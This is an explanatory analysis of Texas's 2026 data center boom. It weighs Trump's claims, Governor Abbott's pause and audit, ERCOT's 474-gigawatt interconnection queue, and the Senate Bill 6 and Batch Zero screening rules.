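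These cases are consistent if the gains and losses fall on different governments. A county or school district can gain a lot from a data center while the state gives up far more in sales tax, as Texas also does for qualifying sites. Trump's promise of "far lower taxes" could come true in a small county with a large campus if local officials negotiate a modest abatement and use the money to cut rates. The promise is much less plausible for the state as a whole.

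### Whether projects would go elsewhere

Texas competes with other states for data centers. OpenAI plans a campus in Ohio with its own $33 billion power plant, and Meta recently raised the number of plants for its Louisiana campus from three to ten, according to SiliconANGLE. Neither company is known to have moved that work from Texas, but both projects show that developers can find sites for very large campuses elsewhere.

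Diode's withdrawal from Henderson County is the clearest example of a developer giving up on a Texas site, but it does not support Trump's argument. According to the Office of the Texas Governor, Abbott announced the withdrawal on July 23. That was eleven days before the pause, so the pause cannot have caused it.

By August 12, the large companies Google, Rowan and CleanSpark had agreed to comply with Abbott's terms, and Power House Data Centers, CoreWeave and Emergent Data Centers followed a week or so later, as Lichtenberg reported. Google had a large investment to protect, so it had good reason to stay on friendly terms with the governor. The pledges are weak evidence that companies will keep building in Texas, because a company can promise to comply there and still put its next campus in another state.

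NOTUS's *Trump Says Communities That Oppose Data Centers Will End Up* quotes Trump's claim in the August 31 post that there are "plenty of other places that want them". That was also becoming less true, and a developer who left Texas to avoid scrutiny could easily face more elsewhere. New York had its moratorium, and Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, signed an order in August requiring local approval before building permits are issued. According to Lichtenberg, eight states had passed laws in 2026 rolling back tax subsidies for data centers, and Virginia had imposed a new tax on their energy use. Jones Day described a bipartisan shift among states from courting data centers to regulating them.

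The risk for Texas grew as the uncertainty went on. Kearney and Crooks wrote that Abbott's change of course had put tens of billions of dollars of planned projects in jeopardy and raised doubts about whether developers would get back hundreds of millions in grid deposits. After Hinojosa won the election, developers also faced an incoming governor who had promised a longer halt. A lender who could accept a delay until December might not accept one with no clear end. The projects could still go ahead, though. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said after the election that its members would keep building, according to The Dispute Index's *Hinojosa's pause on new Texas data center approvals* (2026).

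Trump was probably right that a state which refused data centers for years would lose many of them. There is a much weaker case that Texas would lose many by pausing for several months, given what drew developers there.

### "Bigger than oil"

Trump did not say what he was measuring, and the answer depends on it. The comparisons below use round figures and are only rough.

Texas produces about 2 billion barrels of crude oil a year, worth about $140 billion at $70 a barrel. Industry estimates of the cost to build and equip an AI data center vary widely, but $40 billion per gigawatt is near the middle. At that cost, developers adding 3.5 gigawatts a year would spend as much as the state's oil sells for. That is quite possible, since roughly 100 gigawatts are planned. Trump's claim is therefore most plausible as a statement about investment.

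But investment is money that companies spend, and more than half of it goes on chips and other equipment, most of which come from outside Texas. Sales of oil extracted in Texas generate royalties for Texas landowners and for the state's school and university endowments. The state also collects a 4.6 percent production tax on oil, and it has no comparable tax on computing.

Trump's comparison is harder to defend on tax, but not impossible. The Texas Oil & Gas Association, a trade group, put the industry's state and local taxes and state royalties at about $27 billion in fiscal year 2024. To pay that much in property tax alone, at a combined local rate of 1.5 percent, data centers would need $1.8 trillion of taxable property. At $40 billion per gigawatt, that is 45 gigawatts of new, fully taxed data centers, more than half of ERCOT's record peak demand. Abatements and aging equipment would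 raise that figure.

Trump's claim is weakest on jobs. Oil and gas production employs roughly 200,000 people in Texas. If developers built all 100 gigawatts as 500-megawatt campuses, there would be 200 campuses, and each would need about 1,000 permanent workers to match that total.

| Measure | Texas oil and gas | What data centers would need to match it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly spending or sales | About $140 billion of crude oil, at $70 a barrel | 3.5 gigawatts of new capacity a year |
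| Taxes and state royalties | About $27 billion a year | 45 gigawatts, new and fully taxed |
| Permanent jobs | About 200,000 in production | 1,000 workers at each of 200 campuses |

The table leaves out what the AI companies might earn. If AI becomes as valuable as its makers expect, the computing done in Texas could be worth far more than the oil. But most of that income would go to companies and shareholders elsewhere, and Texas would keep mainly property tax, wages and payments to local suppliers. The Next Web's *‘Data centres could be bigger than oil’* called Trump's claim "a bet, not a fact", because it depends on demand continuing to grow and on enough power being available. Trump's wording, "could be", is easier to defend than his conclusion that Texas was already making a mistake.

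### China

Trump claimed that opposition to data centers helps China and, separately, that China was paying for the opposition. He made the second claim in the Punchbowl interview and said he would raise the matter with China's president, Xi Jinping, but he offered no evidence, according to The Next Web.

The claim that refusal helps China deserves more attention, because training and running AI models takes computing power, and a country that builds less of it will be able to do less. Trump told Cohen that the United States led China in AI "by a lot", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says the US leads the AI race with China*, but The Next Web noted that by one measure the lead had shrunk to a record low. If the race is close, delays in the largest American market for new data centers do more harm, so a smaller lead would strengthen Trump's case against the pause.

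This premise and Trump's warning about losing projects to other places can't both apply in full to the same project. If a project that Texas turns away goes to Ohio, Texas loses the money, but the United States keeps the computing power and China gains little. If no other state will take the project, the United States loses computing power, but Texas hasn't lost the project to a rival state.

Trump could reply that some projects would be cancelled rather than moved, and that moving takes time. A developer who starts again in another state needs new land, new permits and a new grid study, which can take a year or more. Texas also has such a large share of planned capacity that other states might struggle to absorb it. Both points are sound, so a long refusal by Texas would be a national concern. They apply much less to an audit, because a developer keeps its land and its place in the queue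 during one.

### Power plants of their own

Some data centers do have their own power plants, and the Ohio and Louisiana projects show how large those plants can be. Others will draw from the grid, as Axios pointed out in its check of Trump's claim. The Texas connection queue is enough to show that his claim is too broad, because every project in it has asked for a grid connection. A developer sure of generating all its own power would have little reason to ask for one.

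A site that requests a grid connection may not draw power from the grid every day. Some developers want a connection only for backup or to sell surplus power. Others plan to run on the grid at first and build a power plant later, or the reverse. But in each case ERCOT has to know when the site will draw power and how much, which is the kind of information the audit was meant to collect.

Timing also weakens the claim. A large gas plant takes years to build, and gas turbine makers have long waiting lists. If a data center is ready before its power plant, it either waits or uses grid power in the meantime, when supply may already be tight.

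Trump also exaggerated how much electricity data centers need. He told Punchbowl that one can need "more electricity than the entire nation uses", The Next Web reported. No site needs nearly that much. Meta's Louisiana campus, one of the largest planned anywhere, is expected to hold 10 gigawatts of computing equipment, equal to about 2 percent of average US electricity use.

If data centers supplied all their own power, Abbott's concern about the grid would mostly disappear. But Texas would need a way to find out which ones did, and until August most of them had not answered the state's questions.

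### What the Trump administration did, and whether it could overrule Texas

Trump's main policy on power costs is the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. He promoted it at a White House event with technology companies on March 4, 2026, where he called the thinking behind it "sort of my idea", according to Senate Democrats (2026). An update in late July asked companies to "build, bring, or buy" the power they need and to pay for the infrastructure that goes with it.

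The pledge is voluntary, as Bedayn and colleagues noted. A company that breaks it may be embarrassed, but the pledge gives no regulator the power to refuse a connection or send a bill. State utility commissions can do both, so on this point Trump's policy depends on states like Texas to turn the promise into rules. Abbott tried to do so with his June directive on infrastructure costs.

The administration also made it easier to build power plants. In July 2026 the EPA issued guidance that plants not connected to the public grid fall outside the Acid Rain Program, the part of the Clean Air Act that limits sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides from power plants. Other air pollution rules still apply, including the permits TCEQ issues.

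That guidance fits poorly with the rest of Trump's plan. He and Vance said data centers would send their spare electricity to the grid, which would lower everyone's rates. But a plant that relies on the EPA's guidance has to stay off the public grid, so it can't sell its surplus there.

Trump signed an executive order in July 2025 directing federal agencies to speed up permit reviews for large data centers and make federal land available for them. The House of Representatives passed the SPEED Act, a bill to shorten environmental reviews, in December 2025, but the Senate had not passed it by late August 2026. Neither measure would do much for a data center on private ranchland in Texas. Such a project needs federal permits only in particular cases, such as when it would fill in protected wetlands, and the approvals Abbott held up were state approvals.

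Trump had no obvious legal means of forcing those approvals through. Texas regulates how customers connect to ERCOT's grid, largely outside FERC's jurisdiction. The energy secretary can issue emergency orders to ERCOT, and has done so in extreme weather, but that power is meant for electricity shortages, which connecting more large customers would make worse.

Congress has more power to intervene, because data centers and the electricity they use are part of interstate commerce. It could pass a law limiting how states can block data centers, but under the Supreme Court's federalism decisions, it probably could not order PUCT's staff to process applications.

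In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI. In it, he directed his advisers to draft a bill that would override many state AI laws, but not to propose overriding lawful state rules on data center infrastructure, apart from general changes to permitting.

That left Trump with persuasion and the interstate competition he had warned Texas about. After Hinojosa's victory, Trump said he would work with states that wanted data centers, according to The Dispute Index.

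## How much of the 474 gigawatts is real demand

Abbott based his case for the pause on the amount of power requested for projects in the Texas queue. In its August 3 announcement, his office put the requests at about 474 gigawatts, "more than five times" the grid's record peak demand, and attributed roughly 90 percent of them to data centers. It warned that this "unprecedented load growth" could endanger the grid's reliability.

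The 474-gigawatt figure came from ERCOT. *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), a presentation to a state Senate committee on July 29, gave the same total as of June. Abbott's office was wrong to call this figure growth, because an interconnection request is only an application. The total is the power all applicants hope to draw once their sites reach full size, which some will not do until 2033.

### Requests, plans, Batch Zero and running sites

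Applicants have requested 474 gigawatts, about 80 times the large loads already running in April. Those loads came to 5.9 gigawatts, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*. About 205 gigawatts were eligible for Batch Zero, according to a preliminary ERCOT count that Vegas also presented. Torsten Sløk estimated planned capacity in Texas at roughly 100 gigawatts.

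| What the total covers | Gigawatts | Date | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests to connect large loads to ERCOT's grid | 474 | June 2026 | Vegas |
| Large loads eligible for Batch Zero | About 205 | July 28, 2026 | Vegas |
| Data centers planned in Texas | About 100 | August 2026 | Sløk |
| Large loads running on ERCOT's grid | 5.9 | April 2026 | Data Center Frontier |

More capacity qualified for Batch Zero than Sløk counted as planned, probably because the two counts follow different rules. ERCOT includes crypto mines and factories, counts the full size each applicant requests, and knows of unannounced projects. An outside count depends mostly on what developers have made public.

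Most requests were at an early stage in April. ERCOT had received no engineering studies for 321 gigawatts of the 445.8-gigawatt total, or 72 percent. It was reviewing studies for another 93.7 gigawatts. Projects totaling 22 gigawatts had met its study requirements, and 3.2 gigawatts had permission to switch on but were not yet operating. These figures add up to 445.8 only with the 5.9 gigawatts already running, so ERCOT's total includes sites already in operation. The 474 gigawatts probably includes them too.

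ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) bases the 5.9 gigawatts on each site's highest consumption to date, whenever that occurred, so the sites may never have drawn the full total at once. The figure covers all large loads, not only data centers, but it leaves out data centers too small to count as large loads. Walton reported that in April ERCOT knew of 157 medium-sized data centers and crypto mines, totaling almost 8.8 gigawatts, that utilities expected to connect at some point.

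In August, 17 large loads, most of them data centers, had passed every ERCOT check except final approval to switch on, so they were much closer to operating than most of the queue. Their combined demand would build up to about 6.6 gigawatts over roughly five years.

### The arithmetic behind "more than five times"

Hourly demand in ERCOT had already passed the August 2023 record of 85.5 gigawatts when Abbott wrote his letter. It reached 91.1 gigawatts on July 22, 2026, according to the federal Energy Information Administration's *Hourly peak load in ERCOT set a new record* (2026). Abbott's "more than five times" is correct for both records, since 474 gigawatts is 5.5 times the old one and 5.2 times the new one.

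"A 500 percent increase" in demand would be about right only if developers built every project and all of them drew full power when everyone else's demand peaked. The table adds the requests to the July record, first on those assumptions and then with a fifth and a tenth of the capacity built.

| Share of requests built | Added demand (GW) | New peak (GW) | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 percent | 474.0 | 565.1 | 520 percent |
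| 20 percent | 94.8 | 185.9 | 104 percent |
| 10 percent | 47.4 | 138.5 | 52 percent |

Peak demand rose by less than 6 gigawatts between the 2023 record and the 2026 one. Even a tenth of the queue, the bottom row of the table, would add eight times as much. If those sites drew only 80 percent of their requested power at the peak, they would add 38 gigawatts.

ERCOT's forecasts show how counting requests too generously can inflate projected demand. A preliminary forecast in April 2026 put peak demand at 367.8 gigawatts in 2032, including more than 250 gigawatts from large loads. ERCOT itself considered that forecast wrong, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas grid regulator to consider new rules for data centers* (2026). Utility Dive cited a much lower ERCOT projection of 154 gigawatts by 2035, and a projection of 120 gigawatts in 2030 from the consulting firm Ascend Analytics.

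Those lower forecasts exceed the July record by 63 and 29 gigawatts. If data centers and other large loads caused all of that growth, it would equal 13 percent and 6 percent of the queue. So a tenth is a reasonable but rough guess at how much of the queue will turn into demand over the next several years.

ERCOT forecasts demand much more accurately a few months ahead. Its predicted peak for summer 2026, just over 92.2 gigawatts according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Power surge* (2026), was about 1 percent above the July record. A forecast for the coming summer depends mainly on weather and existing customers, while one for 2032 depends on which applicants are serious.

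### Why requests overstate demand

Until the rules changed, joining the queue cost almost nothing. A company only had to fill out an information form, The Texas Tribune reported. Even Senate Bill 6's minimum study fee of $100,000 is only 0.0005 percent of the $20 billion that the 500-megawatt ranch project would cost at $40 billion per gigawatt.

A cheap place in the queue attracts people who do not intend to run a data center. A good chance of a grid connection makes land more valuable, so a speculator can file a request, wait, and try to sell the site to a technology company. Matthew Boms, who heads the Texas Advanced Energy Business Alliance, a trade group, described a "gold rush" of speculators who had not done the work needed to finance and build anything.

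Serious developers inflate the total too. Suppose the ranch developer doesn't know which utility can supply 500 megawatts soonest. The developer would sensibly apply in three counties and build wherever approval comes first. ERCOT then counts 1,500 megawatts for one data center. Developers also tend to request more than they will use at first, because adding capacity later could require another study.

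The pace of filing also casts doubt on the total. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that ERCOT was tracking 56 gigawatts of requests in September 2024 and 205 gigawatts about a year later. By March 26, 2026, the total was 410 gigawatts, up 178 gigawatts since the end of 2025, according to ERCOT's *Interconnection and Grid Analysis Update* (2026). Developers filed 198 requests in those three months, compared with 225 in all of 2025. The industry's real plans for Texas probably did not grow by more than three-quarters in a single winter. A rush to file before the rules changed better explains much of the increase.

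Jeff Billo, ERCOT's vice president for interconnection, told the board in June that ERCOT had little information about most requests. In some cases the applicant had not confirmed where the site would connect, according to New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW*. But Billo pointed out that some projects had no study because their utility had not got to them yet. A missing study is therefore weak evidence that a project is fake.

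There is also good evidence of substantial real demand. AEP Texas, a utility, reported 41 gigawatts of contracted additions through 2030 that met its Senate Bill 6 criteria, 88 percent of them for data centers, according to Data Center Frontier. This one utility's additions equal 45 percent of the whole grid's record peak. CenterPoint, which serves the Houston area, expected 14 gigawatts of its projects to qualify for Batch Zero and its load to grow by half by the end of 2029 (Walton, 2026, *CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas’ ‘Batch Zero’ large-load interconnection*).

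Utilities earn money by building lines, so they have some reason to be optimistic. AEP also cautioned that timing would depend on available resources. Ascend forecasts that the entire grid will grow by 29 gigawatts by 2030, less than AEP's contracts alone, so it must expect many contracted sites to open late, draw less than planned or never open.

### How Senate Bill 6 sorts the applicants

Senate Bill 6 is meant to make false or duplicate requests expensive, or at least visible. An applicant with a site of 75 megawatts or more must pay the study fee, show control of the land, put up security, and disclose whether it is pursuing a substantially similar request elsewhere in Texas. That disclosure would expose the ranch developer's other two applications. It wouldn't reveal that a developer is choosing between Texas and Ohio, because applicants only have to disclose requests in Texas.

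The law also requires large loads that connect after 2025 to install equipment that lets utilities cut their power when a shortage forces rolling outages. Before the law, a utility short of power might have had to black out neighborhoods while a large data center nearby kept running. ERCOT can also direct sites with substantial backup generators to run them or use less power.

Another provision covers data centers that want to locate beside a power plant already serving the grid. If a 500-megawatt data center took the output of a 500-megawatt plant, everyone else would lose that supply, even though the data center drew nothing over the public lines. If the plant existed before September 1, 2025, its owner needs PUCT's approval after an ERCOT study, and the plant must stay available to the grid in an emergency. As Vegas told the senators, a new plant built along with a data center doesn't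 face this restriction because it takes away no existing supply.

Under a PUCT rule that took effect on March 1, 2026, forecasts after 2026 will count a large load only if its developer has signed a connection agreement that meets the commission's new standards, according to ERCOT (2026). If this requirement had applied to the April forecast, ERCOT would have had far less reason to publish a forecast it didn't believe.

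### What Batch Zero adds

Batch Zero is a harder test than the law's fee because it requires finished engineering work. Developers had to have a qualifying study by July 10, 2026, and most also had to supply a computer model of how the site would behave during a grid disturbance. ERCOT offered no extensions.

Those two requirements removed a large part of the queue. On July 28, ERCOT counted 315 projects totaling 274 gigawatts that had no qualifying study, and 47 projects totaling 20 gigawatts that had a study but no model. The remaining 326 projects were eligible. The chart adds up to 688 projects and 498 gigawatts, which is slightly more power than the June total but far fewer projects than the 1,800 reported in the news, possibly because the two counts define a project differently.

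ERCOT divides applicants into three classes, which it described in a June explainer (ERCOT, 2026):

- **Base load:** Earlier studies have already settled how much power the project can draw, and the project keeps that amount. On July 28 this covered 150 projects and 65 gigawatts.
- **Studied load:** The project enters the joint study and may get all of the power it asked for, part of it, or nothing until a later batch. This covered 127 projects and 114 gigawatts.
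- **Excluded load:** The project waits for a later batch.

ERCOT had not yet decided whether to classify another 49 projects, totaling 25 gigawatts, as base or studied load. Studied projects, the least settled requests, averaged about 900 megawatts, compared with about 430 for base projects.

The joint study sets a yearly allowance for each project from 2028 to 2032 and identifies the lines that the grid would need. After the study, ERCOT planned to give developers until June 2027 to post financial security and prove that they control their sites. Vegas's timetable set the security at $50,000 per megawatt, which a speculator with no customer would find much harder to justify than filing a form.

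Developers can improve their chances by relying less on the grid. If the ranch had its own 300-megawatt gas plant, ERCOT could treat it as needing only 200 megawatts of transmission capacity. A developer who let ERCOT cut the site's power draw when nearby lines were overloaded could connect before the utility had finished all the upgrades.

The tests still let through a lot of capacity. *ERCOT Large Load* (Haubert, 2026) reports that in June, before the deadline, the data company Enverus estimated that only 55 projects with 21.7 gigawatts would make it into Batch Zero. ERCOT's preliminary total was more than nine times that. Enverus worked from its own list of 197 projects and may have missed many, but developers also had strong reasons to produce whatever documents the rules required. Webb reported that officials considered only 65 of the roughly 200 eligible gigawatts most likely to be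 built by 2032.

### Does the growth endanger the grid?

Abbott's warning is right only if enough of the projects in the queue open soon enough to strain the grid and new power plants don't keep up. The data centers would also have to keep running at full power when electricity is scarce, and ERCOT would have to connect them despite the risk. The evidence is mostly against him on how soon the projects will open and mixed on the rest.

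Batch Zero's first allowances are for 2028, and most projects would take years after that to reach full size. Only the 17 sites awaiting final approval were likely to add much demand before then. A pause of a few months in 2026 could therefore do little to prevent a near-term shortage. Its more important effect could be on what ERCOT promised for later years.

Power plant developers have their own queue, which at the end of June held 1,949 requests for about 463 gigawatts, nearly as much as the large loads had requested. Neither total is a forecast, but if both are taken at face value, the demand looks much less dangerous than it does alone. However, 72 percent of the proposed supply was solar and batteries, while gas made up 78 gigawatts.

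Actual construction is a better guide to supply. Texas added about 23 gigawatts of generation between 2024 and 2025 and expected another 9 gigawatts in early 2026, according to Latitude Media. Those additions helped the grid through the summer of 2026. When demand set its record on July 22, gas supplied 48 percent of the power and solar supplied 32 percent, or about 29 gigawatts, Utility Dive reported. Prices stayed low that week, which analysts attributed partly to solar growth, according to S&P Global (2026). Doug Lewin, who works on Texas energy markets for Google, noted on July 30 that demand had passed the pre-2026 record seven times that month without an emergency. Lewin isn't neutral, since Google wants to build in Texas, but his point is fair.

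However, solar helps most on hot July afternoons, and data centers also run after dark. In its outlook for October, ERCOT (2026) put the highest risk of a shortage in the evening, although it rated the chance of an emergency well below its threshold for concern. Projects due in the last quarter of 2026 included about 4.0 gigawatts of generation and 3.9 gigawatts of large loads, according to Billo (2026), in *Interconnection and Grid Analysis Update*. But 2.1 gigawatts of that generation was solar, which produces nothing at night. The rest was 1.1 gigawatts of batteries and 0.7 of wind, with no gas. In ERCOT's North zone, 1.9 gigawatts of new load would arrive alongside 0.2 gigawatts of wind.

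New gas plants are coming more slowly. In June, Billo reported that ERCOT had approved the first plant backed by the Texas Energy Fund, the state's program to finance new generation. The plant's capacity is 459 megawatts, slightly less than the ranch project would draw.

Large loads in Texas already tend to cut their use voluntarily at summer peaks, because doing so lowers their transmission charges. Demand still rose to a record on July 22, as Grid Status' *Another Record Bites the Dust* describes. Crypto mines cut their use readily, since an idle mine loses only a few hours of modest income. An AI data center that does the same leaves much more expensive equipment idle.

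Still, the cost of shutting down is small compared with that of a long wait for a connection. Suppose the ranch project's $20 billion of buildings and equipment lose their value evenly over five years, a harsh assumption for the buildings. Shutting down for 50 hours a year would waste about $23 million of that value each year, while opening a year late could cost far more in lost business. The grid also has spare capacity in many other hours. In the record week that ended on August 22, demand averaged 74.5 gigawatts, according to EIA's *Weekly average load in ERCOT continues near record high* (2026), almost 17 gigawatts below the July peak. Some of that gap falls at night, when solar plants produce nothing, so data centers could not safely use all of it.

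In 2026, ERCOT was still planning its automatic system for turning down flexible sites. The system would take 8 to 12 months to build, and ERCOT scheduled it for 2027. The emergency rules in Senate Bill 6 apply regardless, but cutting off data centers during an outage is a last resort.

When PUCT approved Batch Zero, ERCOT (2026) promised that large users would connect only "in quantities and locations" that the grid could reliably support. This promise is the best answer to concern about the 474 gigawatts of requests. If only 60 gigawatts can safely connect by 2032, the other applicants will get a smaller allowance or wait, however many there are.

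The weakness in that reply is that Batch Zero mainly tests the transmission network. It can establish that the lines to the ranch will carry 500 megawatts, but it can't ensure that there will be enough power plants to supply them on a cold, still January evening. Texas relies on electricity prices as the incentive for companies to build plants, and doesn't require them to build a set amount. If data centers open faster than power plants, the grid could run short even though every site had passed its study. Abbott had good reason to worry about a shortage, but neither his letter nor the size of the queue measures that risk.

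The best-documented danger is sudden disconnection, which involves far less power than the 474 gigawatts in the queue. According to Data Center Frontier, ERCOT reported in June that a disturbance could cause four groups of large loads to drop off the grid together, removing more than 3.2 gigawatts. It mainly blamed poor ride-through at large computing sites, the problem that the standards approved in August address. This risk would be a reason to test each site before it connects even if the queue held only 20 gigawatts. Texas RE, which monitors grid reliability in the region, also described the rapid growth of large computing loads as a challenge in *Large Load Development*, and welcomed Batch Zero as a way to meet it.

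### Whether the figures justified a pause

The 474 gigawatts of requests was a strong argument for better filtering, because the old process had attracted far more requests than planners could study or developers were likely to build. But Texas had already acted on this by the time Abbott wrote his letter. Senate Bill 6 was a year old, and PUCT had approved Batch Zero more than six weeks earlier.

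A short pause could fix one gap in that process. ERCOT had planned to check documents such as land agreements, equipment orders and contracts with the data center's future users, but only for a sample of projects, and only after classifying them. If a base project turned out to have no customer, ERCOT would have reserved power for it during the study, and removing it could change the results for its neighbors. Batch Zero projects could also take most of the power available until 2032, according to Webb, so a false claim might keep a real data center or factory waiting for years. It made sense to check every applicant before the study began, even if it caused some delay.

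The figures gave much less support for holding back the 17 sites that had reached the final step. The queue's total doesn't show whether a particular site is safe to switch on, and ERCOT had already studied how these sites would affect the grid's stability. Abbott could have let ERCOT decide on them one at a time while it checked the rest. That would have kept the benefit of the audit at a lower cost than a general halt. *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) reports an estimate by the research firm BloombergNEF that a general halt could delay 49.8 gigawatts and cost projects up to $15 billion.

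## How the audit of data centers was run

ERCOT divided the audit into two reviews. It checked whether each large project in Batch Zero met the entry requirements PUCT had approved in June, and it separately asked data center developers about the subjects in Abbott's letter, including tax breaks, water and noise. A project could lose its place in Batch Zero by failing the eligibility check, but ERCOT's plan did not specify any answer about water or noise that would count as a failure. As of December 7, 2026, ERCOT had not published findings from either review.

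### From the letter to the first classifications

PUCT first discussed Abbott's order in public at an emergency meeting on August 14. Chad Seely, ERCOT's general counsel, told the commissioners that ERCOT was moving its planned checks "to the front of the line" (Cobler 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers*).

On August 20 the commissioners unanimously approved three exceptions to the planning rules, Nguyen reported in *Public Utility Commission of Texas Approves ERCOT’s Batch Zero Deadline Extensions*. The most important moved the deadline for classifying projects from August 7 to August 31 and let ERCOT make the classifications conditional on the audit.

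Another exception let projects into ERCOT's quarterly stability assessments before their classifications were final. A large site can't open until it has been through one of these assessments. According to ERCOT (2026), in its presentation to the August 20 meeting, the six projects in the August round, totaling about 2 gigawatts, would otherwise have lost their chance to open in early 2027. The 17 that might join the November round, totaling 6.9 gigawatts, hoped to open that spring. (The 17 sites waiting for final approval to switch on in 2026 were different projects.)

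The last exception gave ERCOT more time to review developers' computer models. Of the 290 models it had reviewed, only about 18 percent were acceptable on the first try, so nearly 240 needed corrections. ERCOT blamed its own processing limits and the wide variation in what developers had sent. Parts of Batch Zero would therefore probably have run late even without Abbott's letter.

ERCOT missed the new deadline too. It sent out a notice, *Delayed Issuance of Batch Zero Conditional Classifications* (2026), on the evening of August 31, and utilities received the classifications on September 3. According to ERCOT's *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026), a project's place could depend on passing verification, on fixing its computer model, or on PUCT excusing it from a requirement it had missed.

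By the July deadline, ERCOT had received 41 requests from developers to be excused. It did not plan to put 27 of them before the commission, including all 21 from developers who lacked a finished engineering study. It was willing to consider 11, nine of which concerned the deadline for posting financial security.

Baker Botts' *ERCOT Batch Zero* (2026) warned clients that developers had three business days to dispute a project's move to another class. For the ranch developer, a move from base to studied load would have meant giving up a settled 500 megawatts for whatever the joint study allowed. Developers left out of the batch had to use ERCOT's general procedure for resolving disputes.

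### How many projects ERCOT checked

News reports gave at least three different sizes for the audit, partly because its two reviews covered different groups. The eligibility check applied to large loads in Batch Zero that had not yet switched on, including a few factories. The community survey left out the factories but added medium-sized data centers and crypto mines (at least 25 but less than 75 megawatts). The survey could reach more than 400 large and medium-sized power users (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December*).

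| Projects | What the number counts | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than 1,800 | Everything waiting in ERCOT's queue, about 90 percent of it data centers | Cobler |
| 250 to 300 | Large projects in Batch Zero due for the eligibility check | Cobler |
| 157 | Medium-sized data centers and crypto mines not yet connected, as of April | ERCOT |
| More than 400 | Large and medium-sized sites due for the community survey | Weber |

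The 157 medium-sized sites and the 250 to 300 large ones add up to between 407 and 457, close to the 465 projects to which ERCOT eventually sent the survey.

Abbott ordered an audit of "all data centers" in the connection process, but ERCOT checked the eligibility of at most about one in six projects in the queue. Those projects accounted for roughly 200 of the queue's 474 gigawatts. Leaving out the rest was sensible because they had to wait for a later batch anyway.

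ERCOT also applied the pause more narrowly than Abbott's letter suggested. It stopped switching on data centers and crypto mines of 75 megawatts or more, but told PUCT that medium-sized ones would continue to connect under the utilities' usual procedures. A 70-megawatt data center could therefore still open in September. ERCOT could also still switch on a finished factory.

### Checking that projects were ready to build

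Developers meet many of Batch Zero's entry requirements with attestations, or formal declarations that something is true. During the audit, ERCOT could ask for the supporting documents, and base projects had to prove the most.

Developers who claimed to have ordered equipment that takes 18 months or more to arrive might have to produce purchase orders and delivery schedules. Those who claimed to have a customer could need a binding contract, while those who planned to use the data center themselves could need an agreement to buy electricity at the site. ERCOT's list of possible evidence also included construction contracts, the substation contractor's license, letters of credit and bank statements. ERCOT planned to visit some base projects that wanted power before April 1, 2027, since inspectors could see whether buildings had gone up at sites due to open within months.

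Suppose the ranch developer had declared that the transformers for a 2028 opening were on order, but the delivery schedule showed them arriving in 2029. ERCOT would have had to point out the inconsistency and give the developer a reasonable chance to explain it. A good explanation might be that a supplier's delay still left enough equipment for the first 100 megawatts. If the developer had no good explanation or never replied, the project would have been out of Batch Zero.

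This part of the audit had a fairly clear standard, most of which came from rules that PUCT had approved before Abbott's order. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) described the result as a "proof-of-readiness framework". However, a project can be ready to build, with its transformers already bought, and still use a great deal of a town's water.

### What the state asked under Abbott's five headings

ERCOT surveyed developers separately about these local effects. Its plan to survey more than 400 sites was public by September 14 (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*). It released the questions on September 18 (Weber, 2026, *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking*).

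The questions had to cover five topics from the governor's letter. The table combines Abbott's wording with summaries by Nguyen, Pillsbury and Data Centre Magazine, and adds the kinds of records that could support an answer before a site opens.

| Heading | What regulators had to find out | What could support the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public subsidies | State and local tax incentives, grants and other public financial help | Tax agreements and grant records |
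| Power | Yearly and peak electricity use, how much the site would generate itself and how, and other steps to reduce its demand on the grid | Power contracts, generator orders and air permits |
| Water and cooling | Yearly and peak water use, where the water would come from, any reuse, and the type of cooling | Supply contracts and engineering drawings |
| Effects on neighbors | Noise, lighting, distance from property lines, traffic, emergency planning and other protections | Site plans and agreements with local officials |
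| Ownership | Who owns and controls the project | Company records |

The answers on subsidies and ownership were the easiest to check because they described things that already existed. Counties have to approve tax abatements in public meetings, so a developer who falsely denied having one could easily be caught. Ownership records could also help identify duplicate requests, which inflate the queue. If the ranch developer had applied for similar sites through three companies with different names, the records might reveal it.

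The answers about electricity and water use were forecasts. ERCOT could check that the ranch developer had designed a closed-loop cooling system, but not how much water the site would use in its third August. The answers about neighbors were partly promises. A site plan shows how far the cooling fans are from the nearest house, but the noise there also depends on the equipment, the terrain and how hard the fans are running.

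On August 20 ERCOT was still finishing the questions, and Seely said staff were working with a consultant on ways to verify some of the answers, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. The day before, state regulators had told a Texas House committee that they had no explicit authority over these community effects and would rely on developers' voluntary attestations, Holland & Knight (2026) reported. The law firm had an interest in the matter because its Austin lobbyists had just set up a data center trade association, but Gleeson had made much the same point about PUCT's powers in his July letter to Abbott.

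### Whether a project could give a wrong answer

ERCOT planned to end the community survey with a report of "key takeaways" and a confidential version naming the projects that had not replied. The plan set no limits on water use or noise and no minimum distance from homes. Abbott had written that any project failing to comply with the audit "must be denied", but the plan's only stated penalty for not replying was being named in the confidential version.

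Patel (2026) wrote in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* that the threat applied to projects that failed to disclose information. On that reading, the ranch developer could report that the site would take half of a small town's water and still comply. PUCT and ERCOT could pass the answer to the Legislature or the town, but neither had a rule for rejecting it.

K&L Gates had pointed out this lack of specifics the day after Abbott's letter. Hinojosa called the audit a late response and said Abbott had not used his full power, since he could have called a special session to pass laws protecting Texans, Inside Climate News reported.

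Regulators said the audit would make an existing process more reliable. Gleeson said its goal was "more certainty and confidence in the Batch Zero process", and ERCOT officials said Abbott had moved up planned checks and added a few standards. That explains the eligibility review well, but it doesn't address critics' concerns about water, noise or tax breaks, the subjects Abbott had added. Calling these additions standards overstated their role, since ERCOT was only collecting answers.

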